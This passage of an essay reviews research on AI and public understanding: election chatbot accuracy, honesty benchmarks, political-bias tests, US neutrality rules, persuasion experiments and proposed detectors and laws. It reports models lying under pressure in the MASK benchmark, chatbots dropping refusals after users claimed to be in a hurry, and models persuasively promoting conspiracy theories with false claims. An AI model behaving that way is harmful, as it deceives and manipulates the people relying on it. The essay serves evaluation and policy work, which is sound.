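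The attempts so far are more modest. The nonprofit VoteMate has built a non-partisan assistant that answers questions about a voter's own ballot, using election data and sources such as Ballotpedia and Congress.gov. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, researchers plan to test whether it gives voters the knowledge they need and to compare its accuracy and neutrality with those of leading general models. Finnveden wanted this kind of trial for reasoning tools.

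Other builders had an agenda, including Gab, another conservative social network. Its chatbot, Arya, gave Brookings conservative answers to almost every question. It rated Republicans at 70 out of 100 and Democrats at 20. Brookings asked each question three times, and Arya changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions.

A lack of investment still holds back good tools, according to Forethought's 2026 article *AI for AI for Epistemics*. As AI takes over more of the development, the tools will get easier to build, and winning trust for the right ones will be harder than building them. Easier development could also help less responsible builders. For example, a good tool to track misinformation currently takes editorial judgment and expertise, which responsible builders tend to have more of. If computing power can replace these, propagandists will be able to build one almost as easily as responsible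 builders can.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) had already suggested ways to speed up adoption, such as better interfaces, a trusted brand, and preparing key institutions to use new tools quickly. The 2026 article adds that organisations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools instead of building their own. This seems like the better use of a small budget, since many voters already use general chatbots. A respected evaluation could improve a product that millions of people already have, whereas VoteMate has to attract its own users.

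### Measuring truthfulness

Finnveden also wants evaluators and auditors to check whether popular AI models are truthful, and refers readers to *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper he wrote with Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and others. *Truthful AI* proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the AI should have been able to tell. An evaluator can apply this standard without proving that the AI meant to deceive anyone. The paper also calls for institutions to test systems before and after release, and warns that political interests could capture those institutions and use them for censorship.

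Honesty requires a separate test, because a model can be wrong without lying. For MASK, a benchmark published in 2025, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI first asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed. They then pressured the models to say something else, for example by giving them a role in which the truth was inconvenient, and counted a contradiction of the earlier answer as a lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

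In his August essay, Finnveden wants independent evaluators to report, besides lie-detection results, how many of an AI's statements are clearly false, whether it contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, and whether it becomes evasive or changes its sources when a topic is politically awkward. They could also test whether people answer questions better or worse after talking to it. By late 2026, researchers and journalists had tried versions of most of these tests.

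McQue's NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), describes a study of seven chatbots before the US midterms. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group ran the study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, putting real voters' questions to Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The news site Bot Mutiny summarises the results in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026): in October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline.

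Claude gave wrong or outdated answers a third of the time, Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth. Six months earlier, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) had discussed helping Claude answer such questions accurately. In response to the study, Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared the developer and consumer versions and found similar results. Disputes like this are a good reason to have outside evaluators, though they should test the product voters actually use.

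The study also found that chatbots generally used less trustworthy sources when asked about opponents' attacks on a candidate. Finnveden wanted evaluators to look for a similar shift in sources.

NPR ran its own test with five chatbots and three invented New York voters: a liberal, a conservative and an independent. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. These refusals weren't much of a safeguard, since every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list after a few more prompts, which often included a claim to be "in a hurry". None gave the independent a list. This isn't necessarily bias, because abortion and gun control separate the candidates more clearly than the cost of living, the independent's main concern.

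Error rates depend heavily on the test. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that researchers at Forum AI had found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. That test used different questions and chatbots from the one that found 13.9%, so the two figures can't be compared to tell whether accuracy improved over the summer.

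Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran the test of what users know after consulting an AI. They had 1,147 people research two of four political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rate true and false statements before and after. Both groups became better at telling true from false. The estimated benefit of research was 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed it by only 0.02.

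The researchers conclude that chatbots work as well as search, but their results are too imprecise to establish this. They had decided beforehand to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, and the plausible range for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. The trial does make it unlikely that these chatbots left people worse informed than when they started, which is the result Finnveden was most worried about.

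### Testing political neutrality

AI companies have mostly designed their own tests of political bias. Anthropic gives a model pairs of opposite requests and checks whether it puts equal effort into both. For example, Anthropic asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that the Act weakens it (eWeek, *Anthropic*). In November, Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

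Claude did the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded responses to 250 prompts. Its grades differed most from Claude's on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. So Llama's low score depends partly on the choice of grader.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents another test. The test has 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded to range from liberal to conservative, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*. OpenAI found signs of bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses.

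The public sees much more political slant in the models. Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Stanford's business school reports that on 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning.

Perceived slant and OpenAI's measure can differ without either being wrong. Neither tests truthfulness, since a correct answer may suit one party and two equally detailed essays may both contain falsehoods. For factual questions, Finnveden proposes a better test, in which evaluators collect some questions where the evidence is inconvenient for the left and some where it is inconvenient for the right. They then check whether the model is equally likely to give a straight answer to both kinds. This directly measures whether politics makes a model less truthful. Evaluators would first have to agree on what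 the evidence shows, but that is easier than agreeing on what neutrality is.

Brookings knew of no shared industry benchmark for political bias, and criticised both companies for revealing too little about how they built their tests.

### Government rules and the veil of ignorance

As an alternative to his proposed AI agency, Finnveden suggested that the government could require any AI it uses to be neutral and honest, and set up a non-partisan body to verify this. In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order with a similar requirement. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

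*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) instructs each agency to decide whether a model complies with the principles; there is no non-partisan body to do so. The agency must ask the seller for its usage policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. It may also ask for bias tests and the standing instructions the company gives the model. If the seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

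Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the presidential office that Congress wanted to rely on less when it created the CBO. Therefore, although the rules' requirements for AI resemble those Finnveden proposed, their arrangement for who decides is almost the reverse of his. The rules do use disclosure, as he recommended, and a developer may even build in partisan judgments if users can readily see them.

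The order also gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma, and includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism in it. Whether systemic racism exists in some institution is partly a factual question, and a company that wants federal contracts now has a reason to avoid answering yes. Vought's memo leaves the example out of its statement of the principles, but the order still stands.

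In 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause requiring "unbiased AI", with comments due by 3 August, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. A coalition including EPIC, a privacy group, objected that a draft let the government use its own benchmarks to judge whether models met undefined principles. An administration of any party could use that discretion to push developers towards its own politics, which is the capture that *Truthful AI* warned about.

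In American party politics, it is mostly too late to agree on how to judge chatbots before knowing what they will say. Conservatives have seen enough answers to call the mainstream models biased and build alternatives, and the White House has said which ideas it regards as distortions. A non-partisan body created now would face a fight over its members and test questions before it had tested anything. It still looks possible to agree in advance on narrower methods that haven't yet produced a politically awkward answer, such as using an AI to check compliance with a treaty. Those involved would have to choose the method and its auditors before anyone runs it on a real case.

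## Limiting AI persuasion through experiments and law

Finnveden's last group of projects, on laws against AI persuasion, matters most if AI becomes much better than humans at persuading people, as he predicted it would. Since January 2024, researchers have run several large experiments on how persuasive AI is.

### How persuasive AI is

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards the AI's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

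Those experiments had no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, without telling listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The strongest human persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI was still more persuasive than the debaters and every other human group.

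| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In a separate test, people who talked to AI gave Save the Children about 15p more of a £1 bonus than people who talked to canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

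Finnveden's prediction has come true, at least for text conversations between strangers. His explanation, that AI would have far more practice at conversation, looks less accurate, because its lead over the debaters seems to come mostly from writing faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

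Learning from conversations helped slightly in the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used its predictions to pick the best of at least 12 drafts of each chatbot reply. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and commercial ones 0.6 points more persuasive. Training a chatbot directly on far more conversations might improve its persuasiveness much more, so Finnveden could still be right about the value of experience.

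The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted the listeners from the human–AI comparison again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. One conversation therefore does little lasting harm, but many people use chatbots every week, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. There is some evidence that they might not. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people better than paid humans did, but lost influence over repeated interactions, while the humans did not.

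For elections, it is more useful to compare chatbots with campaign adverts than with debaters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested arguments for giving illegal immigrants in-state tuition at US state colleges. Chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The comparison favours the chatbots, because the video lasted no more than a minute and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. Adverts also reach people who would not agree to argue with a chatbot.

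### Whether true claims have an advantage

Superhuman persuasion would be less worrying if it worked much better for true claims than for false ones. Finnveden calls this asymmetric persuasion. His August 2024 essay for Forethought cited an evaluation in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things, but later experiments have been less encouraging.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

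True claims did have an advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In a later experiment, after an AI argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by 9 points at most. The researchers also told people that the AI in the first experiment had misled them, and used another copy of it to rebut the false claims. Belief then fell below where it had started. This is good evidence that AI can undo the damage, but the correction came immediately, and in real life it may come weeks later or never.

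More persuasive models also tend to be less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, a prompt asking for facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than a basic one. With that prompt, 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, since telling another model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that listeners' sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

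People might learn to distrust an AI that kept misleading them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. People can therefore learn whether to trust an AI on questions that are soon resolved, but most political and ethical questions are not.

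### Training a detector

Since people are bad at noticing when an AI misleads them, Finnveden recommends Tom Davidson's proposal to train AI to detect this for them. Researchers would first collect arguments for conclusions they know to be true and for conclusions they know to be false. An AI would look for features more common in the arguments for false conclusions and describe each clearly enough for a person to recognise it. The researchers would then train a detector to flag those features in new text, and check a random sample of its flags by hand. In later rounds, another AI would try to persuade people who have the detector's help. Whenever it convinced them of something false, the researchers would work out how and add that method to the detector's training.

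Flagging a feature of an argument is useful only if that feature is more common in misleading arguments than in sound ones. Suppose you think an argument is as likely to be misleading as sound. If it has a feature that is three times as common in misleading arguments, the odds that it is misleading rise from even to 3 to 1, or 75%. A feature that is equally common in both doesn't change the odds. If only one argument in ten is misleading, the feature that is three times as common raises the probability from 10% to 25%, so most of the arguments flagged for it would be sound.

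In fact-checks by Costello and colleagues, 22.8% of standard GPT-4o's claims were false when it argued for a conspiracy theory, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. If you start from even odds that the AI is promoting the theory, finding that one randomly chosen claim is false raises the probability to about 84%. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the rates were 5.9% and 4.0%, so a false claim would raise the probability to only about 60%. A good detector would therefore have to find omissions as well as false claims.

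Checking a sample of texts also has limits. If 1% of texts are manipulative and people carefully check 100 at random, they have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one manipulative text. If only 0.1% are manipulative, the chance is under 10%. An AI that misleads people only on rare, important occasions would probably go undetected. The method also depends on conclusions that somebody knows to be true or false, so it could miss tricks that work only in philosophy.

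The most serious objection is that this research would teach manipulators what works. Making an AI as deceptive as possible in order to study it resembles making a virus more dangerous in order to prepare for it. One reply is that manipulators will learn this anyway. In the 2025 experiments, choosing between drafts was enough to make a small open model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, and anyone with modest resources could do the same. Researchers could also release the detector and keep the deceptive model private.

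These replies work well for methods already in use, but less well for new ones. People can check a flag only if they understand the feature behind it, and anyone who understands that feature may be able to copy it. It would make sense to test whether known methods are easier to detect than to use before training an AI to invent more.

### Marking misleading text for readers

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes how such a detector might work. The software would split a text into claims, including implied ones, and look up the relevant passages in the works the text cites. Classifiers would then search for different kinds of misleading rhetoric and rate how serious each case is. The reader would see a light underline or coloured highlight with a one-line explanation, and could hide any category. Writers could use the same tool to catch their own mistakes before publishing.

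The cost per person depends on how many people share it. Someone who reads 30 pages in an hour reads about 600 sentences. Five calls to a language model for each sentence, at 1,000 tokens per call, would use 3 million tokens, which cost from $1 to hundreds of dollars depending on the model. Split among 10,000 readers of a news article, this would be trivial, but a private conversation with a chatbot, where the experiments found AI to be so persuasive, has only one reader.

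Forethought says that early versions of the assessment technology exist, but it cites no trial showing that they improve anyone's judgement. Researchers could easily adapt the conspiracy experiments to run such a trial. Half the participants would see highlights while an AI argued for a true or false claim, and the researchers would compare how far each group's beliefs moved. They would need to include true claims because, if they tested only false ones, a tool that made people doubt everything would appear to work very well.

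### What the law could require

Finnveden isn't sure what anti-persuasion legislation should look like, but he thinks a natural target is content that chatbots write in real time for paying political campaigns. The law could require the chatbot to cite a source for every claim. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation in the 2026 experiments, and few voters would look up that many citations. Journalists and rival campaigns might check them if campaigns also had to keep transcripts.

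Finnveden says it would plausibly be good if such a rule made it hard to build an engaging campaign chatbot. A limit on length and speed would do this more directly. In the 2026 experiments, holding AI to human length and speed cut its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. But it also lowered listeners' ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100, so the limit would hurt honest campaigns somewhat too.

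Finnveden also suggests requiring a campaign's chatbot to take the same positions with every user. This would stop a candidate from promising lower taxes to one voter and higher spending to the next. It would do little to make chatbots less persuasive, since giving a model personal information about its listener added only 0.4 points in the 2025 experiments. The rule should apply only to chatbots that speak for someone, because a student preparing for a debate has good reason to ask a general assistant for both sides.

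#### Paid answers and advertising

Finnveden also proposes making it harder for one organisation to pay another to change what its chatbot says, or banning such deals. This seems the most useful of his proposals. Someone who asks a chatbot which mortgage to choose has no reason to expect that a bank has paid for the answer. They may not find out for years that the advice was bad, and Jones and colleagues showed how poorly people judge an adviser without feedback. Lawmakers could treat a labelled advert beside the answer more leniently, as long as the payment doesn't affect the answer.

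Auditors could look for violations with what Forethought calls flip tests. They would describe the same two mortgages twice, swapping the banks' names the second time, and see whether the chatbot still recommends the same bank. The same test would reveal a chatbot that favours its own developer's products, but a ban on payments between organisations wouldn't make that illegal or stop an owner from giving a chatbot the owner's politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could influence public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

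Existing advertising law might cover some of this. Finnveden didn't know how the law defines an advertisement, and suggested amending it if necessary to include "ad-bots". Ad-bots would be harder to regulate than television adverts, which are the same for every viewer, because a chatbot writes something new for each person. A regulator would need to inspect a sample of conversations, which raises privacy problems that ordinary adverts don't.

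#### Disclosure and watermarks

Finnveden writes that people should know whether they are talking to an AI, and notes that California already had legislation on this. Disclosure prevents one kind of deception but probably won't protect people from being persuaded. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, research so far has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

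Watermarking would put a hidden pattern in AI-generated text so that software could recognise it later. Finnveden says he doesn't know what works in practice. Any watermark helps only if the person running the model leaves it on, and someone running a small persuasive model on their own computer can leave it out. That person is also the least likely to obey a disclosure rule.

#### Free speech and the cost of a rule

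People who value free speech will object to the government regulating how a campaign's chatbot makes political arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals. Those groups would find it hardest to pay for compliance. Rules on disclosure and secret payments hold up best against the free-speech objection because, unlike length limits and bans on false statements, they leave a campaign free to say what it likes.

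Finnveden is wary of bans on false statements. In the August essay he writes that a law against blatant AI falsehoods could be good if the threshold were high and the judges reasonable, but very bad if it became a tool for pushing political agendas. That is easy to imagine given the dispute over the federal neutrality rules. The benefits might also be small. When standard GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average.

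Telling the model to be accurate worked better than this suggests. It cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because the model refused to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations and often argued against it. Some companies have built in similar limits. When Costello and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it tried in 21% of conversations, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried in 88% to 97%. Publishing comparisons like this would put some pressure on the other companies without giving a government the power to decide what is true.

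Finnveden suggests testing any rule about what AI may say before it is adopted, to see whether the rule makes false beliefs harder to spread and how much less useful it makes AI for honest purposes. The accuracy instruction did well on both tests. The effect of arguing against conspiracy theories fell only from 12.9 points to 11.0, which could be chance. But that is just one honest use, and the one most likely to benefit from such an instruction. Only about 2% of the theories participants chose turned out to be true, too few to show whether the instruction would also stop an AI from defending a true claim that sounds like a conspiracy theory. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with real scandals that officials at first denied.
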